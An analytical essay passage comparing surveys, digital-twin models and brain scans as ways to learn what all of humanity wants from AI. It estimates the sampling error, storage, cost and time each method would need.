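Surveys of preferences can rarely be checked against a true figure, but surveys of vaccine uptake can, because health authorities count doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares official counts with surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest survey, which recruited people through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 per round, and a survey by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

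The smallest survey, Axios-Ipsos, was the most accurate. According to *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding*, by May 2021 the Axios-Ipsos estimate was 5 points too high, compared with 14 points for the Household Pulse and 17 for the Facebook survey. A random sample of only eight or nine people would typically miss by about as much as the Facebook survey did.

Surveys in India had a similar result. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys from May to September 2021 with the government's vaccination records. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and overestimated the vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with 2,700 respondents, overestimated it by 14.

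Averaging many surveys doesn't remove this kind of error, because they tend to err in the same direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked the vaccination rates reported by 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. In 29 surveys the error was too large to be due to chance, and 24 of those overestimated vaccination. The eight earliest surveys had a median error of only 2.6 points, perhaps because age and occupation still largely decided who could get a dose. Once anyone could get one, vaccination depended more on people's attitudes, which probably also affect whether they answer surveys.

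Some respondents may also have claimed a dose they hadn't had. Meng's formula does not cover false answers, so the vaccine errors may come from both unrepresentative samples and false answers.

There is no record of how everyone wants the wealth from AI to be shared across the world, so researchers can't check a sample's answers to that question directly. They could check whether their respondents match known facts, such as vaccination rates or election results, and a large mismatch would suggest that the sample may be unrepresentative on other questions too. But a good match would be only weak evidence that the sample is representative on AI, since the American survey shows that the same people can be typical on one question and unusual on another.

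### People whom a worldwide survey would miss

Online surveys miss people who are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet and 2 billion do not, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) reports that the share was 15% in 2005 and passed 50% in 2019. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside, where Ana lives.

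A sample's error also equals the share of people it misses times the difference between those it includes and those it misses. If support for some plan were 10 points higher among people online than among people offline, a survey that reached everyone online would overstate the world's support by 2.4 points. In a typical low-income country, where 68% are offline, the overstatement would be 6.8 points. The worldwide error might be acceptable, but the error in poor countries probably would not be.

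Telephones would help a little, since 84% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, though only 57% do in low-income countries. The cost of a phone and data, and a lack of the skills to use them, are bigger obstacles than coverage, since 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Interviewers would have to visit many of the people they couldn't reach by phone, as they already do for large international surveys.

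Language excludes people too. Anthropic's interviews took place in 70 of the roughly 7,000 living languages, or about 1%. Those 70 probably cover most of humanity, because most people speak a large language as their first or second. But someone discussing her hopes in a second language may give shorter and safer answers. Translators also have to make sure a question means the same thing in every language. If one language's word for "dam" suggests irrigation and another's suggests electricity, a difference between their speakers in support for a dam may come from the wording.

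Children are the largest group that surveys leave out on purpose. The American survey included only people aged 16 and over. Most twelve-year-olds could answer simple questions about their lives, but babies can't, and parents answering for them will mostly report what they want for the child. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could in principle cover what a baby would want as an adult, but those preferences don't exist yet, so they can't be measured.

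Other people could once express opinions but no longer can, because of advanced dementia or brain injury, for example. Relatives can describe what such a person used to want, but they are often wrong. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and others who decide on a patient's behalf predicted the patient's treatment wishes correctly 68% of the time. Better tools could make this group smaller. One of Anthropic's interviewees, a Ukrainian who cannot speak, used Claude to build a text-to-speech program.

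People who are afraid may refuse to answer, or they may give the answer they think is safe. Refusals leave a visible gap in the sample, but false answers look like any others, so they would distort a census as much as a sample. One protection is randomised response, with its private coin toss. Another is the list experiment, in which researchers give half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I oppose the dam". Each person says only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.7, about 30% oppose the dam, and hardly anyone has revealed their own view. Because both methods hide individual views, neither can supply a model of a particular person such as Ana.

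### What weighting can repair

Pollsters correct for missing people by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose an online poll about the dam reaches 200 of the 1,000 adults in Ana's village.

| | Villagers | True support | Respondents | Support among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 500 | 70% | 160 | 75% |
| 40 and over | 500 | 50% | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60% | 200 | 72% |

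The poll overstates support by 12 points, partly because it has four times as many younger respondents as older ones. The pollster knows the two age groups are equally large, so she counts each younger respondent as about 3 villagers and each older one as 12.5. This lowers the estimate to 67.5%. The remaining error comes from differences within each age group. Online villagers support the dam more than offline villagers of the same age, perhaps because they have better-paid jobs and less farmland.

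Weighting by occupation and land might improve the estimate, if the pollster knew how many villagers had each job and how much land they owned. Many countries lack reliable figures of this kind. Even with good figures, the weights may leave out traits that affect people's answers. The Household Pulse survey weighted by age, sex, race and education, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Anthropic's weights don't include how willing people are to join an online panel, which could well affect their views on technology.

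Weighting also reduces precision. In the village, forty older people now stand for half of the population, so one unusual answer among them can shift the estimate a lot. By a standard rule of thumb, the 200 weighted answers are about as precise as 128 equally weighted ones. Meng shows that weights can increase the error if they vary a lot without reducing the data defect correlation enough.

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. The pollster can only assume that the missing people resemble others who did answer.

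### Whether simulated respondents can fill the gaps

Language models offer another way to guess what missing people would say. Most simulated respondents are digital twins of individuals, which predict answers to familiar questions fairly well and to new ones poorly. Imam simulated groups instead in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). He trained a language model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 European countries. Each result showed how one group, such as people of a certain age and sex, answered one question. The model starts with the national result and predicts how a group's answers will differ from it.

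Imam measured the error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. On 278 questions that he had held back, the error was 4.5% for his model, 5.1% for a conventional statistical method, and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the whole country. The improvement is real but small, and nearly all of these questions came from the same families of surveys that he had used for training. In another test on new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were both more accurate than his model. On surveys carried out after the underlying language model's release, which mostly repeated old questions, assuming that each group still differed from the country by as much as it had last time was more accurate than using his model.

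The model also needs a real survey to supply the national result. Imam tried it on a planned closure of part of a metro line. When he gave it a standard estimate of how travellers respond to delays, it predicted that about 12% of the affected riders would change their behaviour. Without that estimate, it predicted 45%, and the length of the delay hardly affected its answers. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows the right figure, but a model that depends this much on an existing estimate can't replace the measurement that supplies it. Imam founded a company that sells the system. Other researchers cannot fully reproduce his results because the training data is undisclosed.

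Europe is also one of the most heavily surveyed places in the world. For herders in a country with no polls, a model would have no published results to learn from. It would have to guess from groups that seem similar, as pollsters do when they weight a sample, and nobody could check the guess without interviewing some herders.

Simulated respondents are more useful when combined with a small random sample. Suppose the twins of all thousand villagers predict 70% support for the dam. Researchers then ask a random hundred villagers, and 60 support it, whereas the twins of those hundred predicted 71. Subtracting the 11-point difference from 70% gives 59%, which is close to the truth. This estimate becomes more precise the better the twins distinguish one villager from another. If r is the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, the twins can reduce the number of interviews needed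 by up to r². That is about 4% at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for new questions, and about 35% at 0.59, the best result in the German test of twins.

Meng similarly advises giving a small, good sample far more weight than its size suggests when combining any sources. A company with a billion chat histories would still need a random sample of a few thousand people to find out how wrong the histories were.

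### The case for a sample

If the aim is to know how preferences are distributed, a random sample needs surprisingly few people. For an evenly split question and a margin of one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, the number is

1.96² × 0.5² / 0.01² ≈ 9,600

Yudkowsky's example of 99% confidence that support lies between 78% and 82% would require surveying only about 2,700 randomly chosen people if the question were about their present preferences.

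In practice the number is higher, because nobody has a list of everyone in the world to draw names from. Survey organisations therefore choose districts at random, with larger districts more likely to be chosen, then choose households within each district and one person within each household. Neighbours tend to think alike, so ten people from one district provide less information than ten from ten districts. If the correlation between neighbours' answers is 0.1, interviewing ten people in each place multiplies the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The survey would then need about 18,000 people, still a modest number for an international survey.

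Refusals are a bigger problem than clustering. If 40% of the chosen people refuse, and support for a plan is 10 points lower among them than among the rest, the estimate will be 4 points too high, however large the sample. To reduce refusals, researchers can afford to visit 18,000 people several times, send someone who speaks their language, and pay them for their time, but they could not do as much for eight billion.

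A census would have to be nearly complete to be more accurate than a large random sample. If it reached 96% of humanity, and the answers of the missing 4% differed from everyone else's by 13 percentage points, it would be about as accurate as a random sample of 9,600 people who all answered. Even legally mandatory national censuses sometimes miss more than 4% of particular groups. The 2020 US census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5%, which the Census Bureau discovered by surveying a sample of households afterward.

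A small sample also makes it possible to measure people's considered views, whereas a quick questionnaire for everyone would record only their first reactions. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers question a random sample, give the participants balanced information and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, then question them again. Ana would see the map of the reservoir before her second answer. These second answers come from real people, but they cover only the shortest of CEV's extrapolations, and the organisers' choice of information and experts can influence them.

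Some people have suggested basing CEV on only a select group, such as winners of the scientific Nobel prizes, partly because recording every brain would be impractical. Choosing people by lottery would be just as practical. Laureates are unusual in wealth, age, education and nationality, so their data defect correlation would probably be large on many questions. The case for choosing them therefore has to rest on the moral claim that their wishes are better than other people's.

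### The case for asking everyone

A sample of 9,600 would contain on average about one member of any group of a million people. A 95% chance of including at least one would take about 25,000 random respondents, or about 25 million for a group of a thousand people. Missing such groups hardly affects an estimate of the world's average opinion, but it matters a great deal if a small group would suffer badly from a decision, or under a version of coherent aggregated volition (CAV) that gives most weight to the worst-served person.

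Researchers can reduce this problem by sampling small groups separately. Sampling a thousand people in each of 7,000 languages would take 7 million people, less than 0.1% of humanity, and give a margin of error of about 3 points for each language. The real total would be lower because many languages have fewer than a thousand speakers. To estimate the world's opinion, researchers would weight each language by its number of speakers. But they have to know in advance which groups matter. Nobody planning such a survey would think to separately sample people whose parents are buried in a valley that someone may flood, as Clara's are.

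Planners could find Clara more easily by announcing the dam and letting anyone explain why they oppose it than by surveying a larger sample or modeling every villager. The objectors would be a terrible sample for estimating support, but planners would need only one of them to mention the graves. People who are offline, busy or frightened may not come forward, so somebody would have to go looking for them.

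A sample is also easier to corrupt than a population. A government that wanted a particular result could threaten or bribe 9,600 people if it learned their names, while rigging an election with billions of voters would take much more effort. Whoever runs the lottery could also cheat, though a public drawing with witnesses would make this harder.

The strongest reason to ask everyone is moral. Few countries would let a random sample choose their government, even if it gave the same result as an election nearly every time. People want a say, and 9,600 strangers cannot consent on their behalf, however closely they resemble the population. AI interviewers make it easier to imagine asking everyone. The Next Web describes governments using them on the scale of a national census to learn what citizens need from public services.

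Even this is a reason to ask people rather than to build models of them. If Ana has a right to refuse to sell her field, someone has to ask her, because even an accurate prediction that she would agree is not her agreement. Likewise, a government that cast everyone's ballot according to a model would not be holding an election, even if the model predicted every vote correctly.

Individual models would be more useful for decisions about one person's own life, which a population average can't settle. Knowing that 60% of the village favours the dam doesn't tell us whether Ana would prefer money or another field in compensation. Usually she could tell us herself. A model is necessary only when she can't, for example because she is unconscious or because an AI acting for her makes thousands of small decisions a day and can't ask about each one. She could review those small decisions afterwards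 and correct the model. If she were unconscious, the model would be used in place of a relative's judgement, so it would need to exceed the 68% accuracy that relatives achieve.

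## Calculations of the data, money and time needed for eight billion people

Questioning or modeling all of humanity would require room to store the data, money to collect it, and enough time to finish before transformative AI arrives. Researchers have published how much data they gathered per person and what they paid for it, so all three can be estimated by scaling those figures up to the world's 8.2 billion people. The estimates are rough, but they are good enough for comparing the methods because the differences between them are so large.

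### How much information a person holds

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone alive a different code, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Such a code would identify Ana, as a passport number does, but would contain no information about what she wants.

The other extreme is everything she has ever learned, which Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated at around a billion bits. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took tests minutes or days later. The tests often used multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory could answer. To correct for guessing, Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never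 seen the material. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

A person who learned two bits every waking second for 70 years and forgot nothing would hold about three billion bits. Landauer estimated that people lose about a billionth of what they hold each second. At that rate, forgetting would cancel out learning at 2 / 10⁻⁹, or two billion bits, so the total can't exceed that. He put the net total after 70 years at 1.4 billion bits. A separate estimate based on vocabulary gave half a billion. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about the size of forty phone photos.

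Much of this is knowledge Ana shares with her neighbours, such as the meanings of words. The estimate leaves out how she would weigh two things she has never compared. Hunter responded to the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, set an upper limit differently, from how fast people can take in information and act on it. A very fast typist types ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion who memorises a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds takes in about 18 bits per second, since a pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. The activities they surveyed range from about 5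 to 50 bits per second, and they use 10 as a round figure. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 4 gigabytes. The genome would add at most 0.8 gigabytes.

This limit would be too low if brains absorb a lot of information unconsciously. Zheng and Meister doubt that they do, and give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to lines that varied by perhaps 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, but that change amounts to only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. One example doesn't settle the question, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* notes that the claim that brains are slow is contentious.

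The limit of 10 bits per second also applies when people report what they want. At that rate, a two-hour interview could convey about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, and a billion bits would take 28,000 hours, or nearly five years of waking days. Implants would not help much, because Zheng and Meister predict that people with them would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already handle.

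However, the figure counts only what affects the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. If Ana hesitates for four seconds before saying "yes" to the dam, the hesitation doesn't count either, though it may show that she is torn. A recording of an interview could therefore contain more evidence about her preferences than the transcript.

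### How far individuals differ from an average brain

In his self-published essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern Branwen (a pseudonym) asks how many bits it would take to turn a computer model of an average human brain into a model of a particular person. If the number is small, researchers could map one brain in great detail and adapt the model to everybody else using information that is cheap to collect, such as diaries, test scores and genomes.

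Gwern thinks few would be enough. Estimates of what people remember are small compared with the brain's apparent capacity. Some patients recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain, which suggests a lot of redundancy. People's traits are partly predictable. He cites a review of twin studies in which genes accounted for about half of the variation in the average trait, and a list of someone's common genetic variants takes up less than a megabyte. Traits also tend to go together, so he expects a single kilobyte of well-chosen measurements to predict a great deal about a person. He attributes much of the rest to chance. If Ana answers a question differently on Tuesday for no lasting reason, he doubts that this is an important part of who she is.

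Some of his conversions are wrong. He calculates that someone who typed through every waking hour of a lifetime would produce about 22 gigabytes of text, but he converts this to 0.22 terabytes instead of 0.022. He estimates that a person memorising strings of digits could pass at most 8.3 gigabytes through short-term memory in a lifetime. His rate of 3.3 bits per second gives about 8.4 billion bits over 80 years, which is about 1 gigabyte. For an hour's reading a day at 40 bits per second he gives 70 megabytes, but the lifetime total is about 500. The corrections strengthen his case, because they reduce the difference between his figures for digits and reading from a factor of more than 100 to a factor of two.

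The weakness in his argument is that the size of a difference in bits doesn't show how much the difference matters. Ana's vote on the dam is one bit. A one-kilobyte profile has 8,000 bits, and a model could get 7,999 right and still get her vote wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed version of Marek, who wants the opposite of everything the ordinary Marek wants, takes very little extra code to describe. Similarly, changing one particular letter of the genome's three billion, in the copies inherited from both parents, causes sickle-cell disease.

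Gwern infers that people's religious and political views rest on a small fraction of the brain, because most of the brain does what other mammals' brains also do. This supports his view that people are similar, but that fraction is what matters to anyone trying to learn what humanity wants. A model made from an average brain with a few adjustments might be right about nearly everything except what people disagree about. Such models could therefore lead an AI following coherent extrapolated volition to act on agreement that does not exist.

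Gwern was mainly asking whether someone's records could preserve her identity after death, and a copy could be good enough for that while being wrong about her view of a dam. His argument is still useful for planning, because if the differences that matter are small, they also take little data to record. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers fit into 1.25 kilobytes. Choosing the ten thousand questions is the hard part, and they would probably not include one about Clara's parents' graves.

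### Storing a record of everyone

The market research company IDC estimated that the world had 7.9 zettabytes (7.9 billion terabytes) of storage installed in 2021 (*Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*). Its *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019) forecast 11.7 zettabytes for 2023. The current total is probably higher, but 11.7 is close enough for comparison.

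| Record | Per person | For 8.2 billion people | Compared with 11.7 zettabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interview transcript | 36 kilobytes | 0.3 petabytes | one 40-millionth |
| Answers to 500 questions | 128 kilobytes | 1 petabyte | one 11-millionth |
| Landauer's estimate of memory | 125 megabytes | 1 exabyte | 0.009% |
| Zheng and Meister's limit, with the genome | 5 gigabytes | 41 exabytes | 0.35% |
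| Emulation of every neuron and connection | 8,000 terabytes | 66 yottabytes | 5,600 times as much |
| Full microscope image of the brain | 1 zettabyte | 8 × 10³⁰ bytes | 700 million times as much |

An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, and a yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes. The first row uses the average transcript length of 6,491 words that Park and colleagues report, and the second uses the size of the record that Peng and colleagues gave each twin. A low-rank preference model would need even less space. Six four-byte weights take 24 bytes per person, or about 200 gigabytes for everyone, which would fit on a laptop.

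The last two rows come from the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They assumed a brain with 10¹⁵ connections and allowed eight bytes for each, four to record where it leads and four for its current state, which gives 8,000 terabytes. They estimated 50 terabytes if it is enough to model groups of neurons instead of single ones, and a million terabytes if the chemistry inside each part of a neuron matters. Nobody knows which level of detail an emulation would need, but even 50 terabytes per person would take 35 times the world's storage.

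Their figure for the microscope image is close to the 1.4 zettabytes implied by the fragment of human cortex that researchers have since photographed.

IDC put the cost of the 7.9 zettabytes of storage at $370 billion, or about $47 per terabyte. At that price, disks for everybody's 500 answers would cost about $47,000. Disks for one emulation would cost about $375,000, and disks for everyone's would cost about $3 quadrillion, which is more than 25 years of the world's economic output.

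Sandberg and Bostrom expected computer memory to become ten times cheaper every 4.8 years. If storage prices fell at the same rate, the money that bought 11.7 zettabytes would buy enough to store everyone's emulation after about 18 years. But Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), writing for IDC, report that rising component prices recently left buyers of business storage paying more for less capacity.

If Gwern is right, researchers wouldn't have to store all of this. They could keep one average brain and record only how each person differs from it, which might take a few gigabytes or less per person. But finding those differences with current methods would mean removing and photographing each brain, then deleting nearly all of the image data. The mouse project needed five microscopes and six months for one cubic millimetre. A human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres, so the same equipment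 would need over half a million years for each person.

### What interviews would cost

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for an interview, a first round of questionnaires, and some games and experiments. At that rate, paying 8.2 billion people would cost about $490 billion, before any other expenses. The interviews would take about 16 billion hours of people's time, and the questionnaires, which typically took 55 minutes, would raise the total to about 24 billion hours.

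The real cost could be much lower or higher. Leaving out the 2.4 billion people under 18 would reduce the payments to about $350 billion. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American figure, so paying everyone in proportion to local incomes would cost something like $80 billion. Adjusting the payments this way might also be fairer, because $60 is several weeks' income for some people, who might feel unable to refuse it. But none of these figures includes the cost of finding people, translating the questions, or visiting the two billion people offline.

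Interviewing everyone within a year would take almost 12 million human interviewers, each doing 1,400 hours of interviews. An AI interviewer would need to hold about 1.9 million conversations at once, day and night, to finish in the same time, which is demanding but conceivable. Park's interviewer generated about 82 follow-up questions per person, or about 670 billion for the whole world. ChatGPT's users were already sending 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, and at that rate they would send 670 billion in about 37 weeks. Voice conversations need more computing than text, but getting people to take part is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in a week by inviting all of its users. At that pace, interviewing everyone would take nearly 2,000 years.

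The money could also be wasted if the interviews covered the wrong subjects. Park and colleagues recommend collecting such rich data only when it will serve many purposes, and note that an interview about fashion would help little in predicting exercise. If a planner spent $490 billion on life stories in 2027, a decision in 2030 might still concern something the interviewers hadn't asked about.

### What asking the models would cost

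Once the transcripts exist, asking the twins a question is cheap. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transcript of 6,491 words is about 8,700 tokens. If a developer charges $4 per million tokens read, asking one twin a question costs about 3.5 cents, and asking all 8.2 billion costs about $0.3 billion. With the longer 500-question records, the same question would cost about $1 billion. Park's team put up to four questions in each prompt. Asking every twin 150 questions this way, with the transcripts, would cost about $11 billion. Developers also charge for the tokens a model writes, including its reasoning, so the actual bills would be higher.

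Paying everyone in the world to answer one more question would cost about $0.8 billion, less than three times the cost of asking their twins. The people Peng's twins were modeled on took 145 minutes to answer about 500 questions, or roughly 17 seconds per question. Park's participants earned about $20 an hour, or about 10 cents for 17 seconds. The twins' main advantage is that researchers don't have to find people, wait for their answers or interrupt their day.

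Consulting more twins doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer to new questions typically missed the real average by 0.352 standard deviations. They calculate that the average of ten real people's answers would be about as accurate. The twins share the mistakes that cause this error, so using billions of them would not reduce it. Park's twins with interviews and questionnaires missed by 0.16 standard deviations on familiar questions, which by the same calculation is about as accurate as asking forty people. For a new question about the world's average opinion, a billion dollars spent on twins might give an estimate no more accurate than phoning ten randomly chosen people would.

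This comparison applies only to averages. Ten people's answers can't show what Ana wants, but her twin may predict this better than a guess would.

### How long it would take to scan everyone

The most efficient decoder that works without surgery still needs about an hour of scanning for each new person. The world has roughly 50,000 MRI machines. If hospitals gave up all of them and they ran continuously without breaking down, scanning everybody for an hour would take almost 19 years. If the project could use them for only six hours a night, it would take 75 years. The deep scans described earlier took about fourteen and a half hours per person, so repeating them for everybody would take 270 years of continuous use.

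At the normal rate of about $600 an hour, one hour each would cost $4.9 trillion. The deep scans would cost about $71 trillion.

More scanners would shorten the project, but giving everyone an hour within a single year would take about 935,000 of them running continuously, almost nineteen times as many as exist. At a million dollars or more each, they would cost close to a trillion dollars, not including staff, shielded rooms or a reliable power supply in Ana's valley. Most people could tell an interviewer what they want in the same hour.

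### AI budgets and AI forecasts

These sums seem less unrealistic when compared with what companies spend on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Interviewing everyone at $60 each would cost about two-thirds of that amount. Asking every twin one question would cost about three and a half hours' worth of that spending, and scanning everyone for an hour would cost nearly seven times the annual total.

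A company that can afford this still has no obvious reason to pay for it. Data centres bring in revenue, while a record of what herders and schoolteachers want from the future would mostly benefit people who aren't the company's customers. But the comparison does show that the industry that might need a global interview programme could afford one.

Forecasts of how much time remains vary widely. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI overtaking the best human researchers during 2027, and its members' own central estimates have ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about AI that does better than nine out of ten professionals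 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it arrives by then. The median for forecasters with excellent records was 2047. Such AI would probably be transformative in practice, though not by definition.

The best precedent for reaching most of humanity quickly is vaccination against COVID-19. Health workers gave at least one dose to about two-thirds of the world's population in roughly two years. But an injection takes minutes rather than the hours needed for an interview, and governments treated vaccination as an emergency. An interview programme that started in 2027 would reach two-thirds of humanity by 2029 if it could match this pace. That would be too late for the scenario in *AI 2027*, but in time for some of the group's other estimates. The remaining third would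 probably take longer, and would include many of the people whom existing data leave out.

Everyone could be scanned before transformative AI only if the slower forecasts are right. A programme that began in 2027 and took over every MRI machine in the world would finish giving everyone an hour-long scan in about 2046, just before the two median forecasts. Deep scans of everyone would take until the 2290s. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, so even if the median expert is right about AI, there might be only one emulated brain by the time it arrives.

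Even under the slow forecasts, a project that needs until 2050 would run a large risk of being late, because the median expert's two answers together imply about a 40% chance (half of 80%) that such AI exists by then. Asking 18,000 randomly chosen people would take months and cost about $1 million at Park's rate, so it could be finished in time under any of these forecasts.

### Keeping the models up to date

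Any record of humanity would start to go out of date while researchers were still collecting it. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die. During a 19-year scanning programme, about 2.5 billion people would be born, and scanning each year's newborns would take up almost a third of the machines' time.

Interviews would be easier to keep up with. If the programme interviewed people when they turned 18, it would add about 130 million interviews a year, at a cost of some $8 billion. Deleting the records of people who had died would cost almost nothing, but somebody would have to decide whether to delete them. If Boris dies a week before the decision about the dam, some people will think his wishes no longer count, while others will think a man who looked after a valley for forty years should still have some say.

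Living people's views also change. If 2% of people changed their minds about a question each year and did not change back, the models of almost 10% of people, or nearly 800 million, would be wrong about it after five years. The true rate surely varies from question to question, and it is hard to measure because people also answer inconsistently when their views have not changed. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with reliability estimates from an American panel that questions people two years apart. Consistency over two weeks was higher on 108 of 131 questions. We would expect this if some opinions change over two years, but it doesn't show how many do.

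Interviewing everyone again every five years would cost almost $100 billion a year and take more than three billion hours of people's time each year. Continuous recording would catch changes sooner. The Kavli HUMAN Project expected to spend about $1,000 a year on each participant. At that rate, recording everyone would cost $8.2 trillion a year, eleven times what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Interviewing a small random sample again each year would be cheaper. Researchers could learn from the answers how fast opinions were changing on each subject, and so which parts of the record to stop trusting, but not whether Ana's own opinions had changed.

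The language models behind the twins change as well. Park and colleagues warn that even a single commercial model may behave differently between versions. When they compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the older GPT-4o, the twins' errors differed. Among twins built from demographics, Opus 5.5 narrowed the spread of answers much more than GPT-4o did. A correction for one model's errors could therefore make the next model's answers worse, so somebody would have to test the twins against real people every time a developer replaced the model. Testing them on a thousand people at $60 each would cost only $60,000, but those people would have to be a fair sample of everyone the twins represent.
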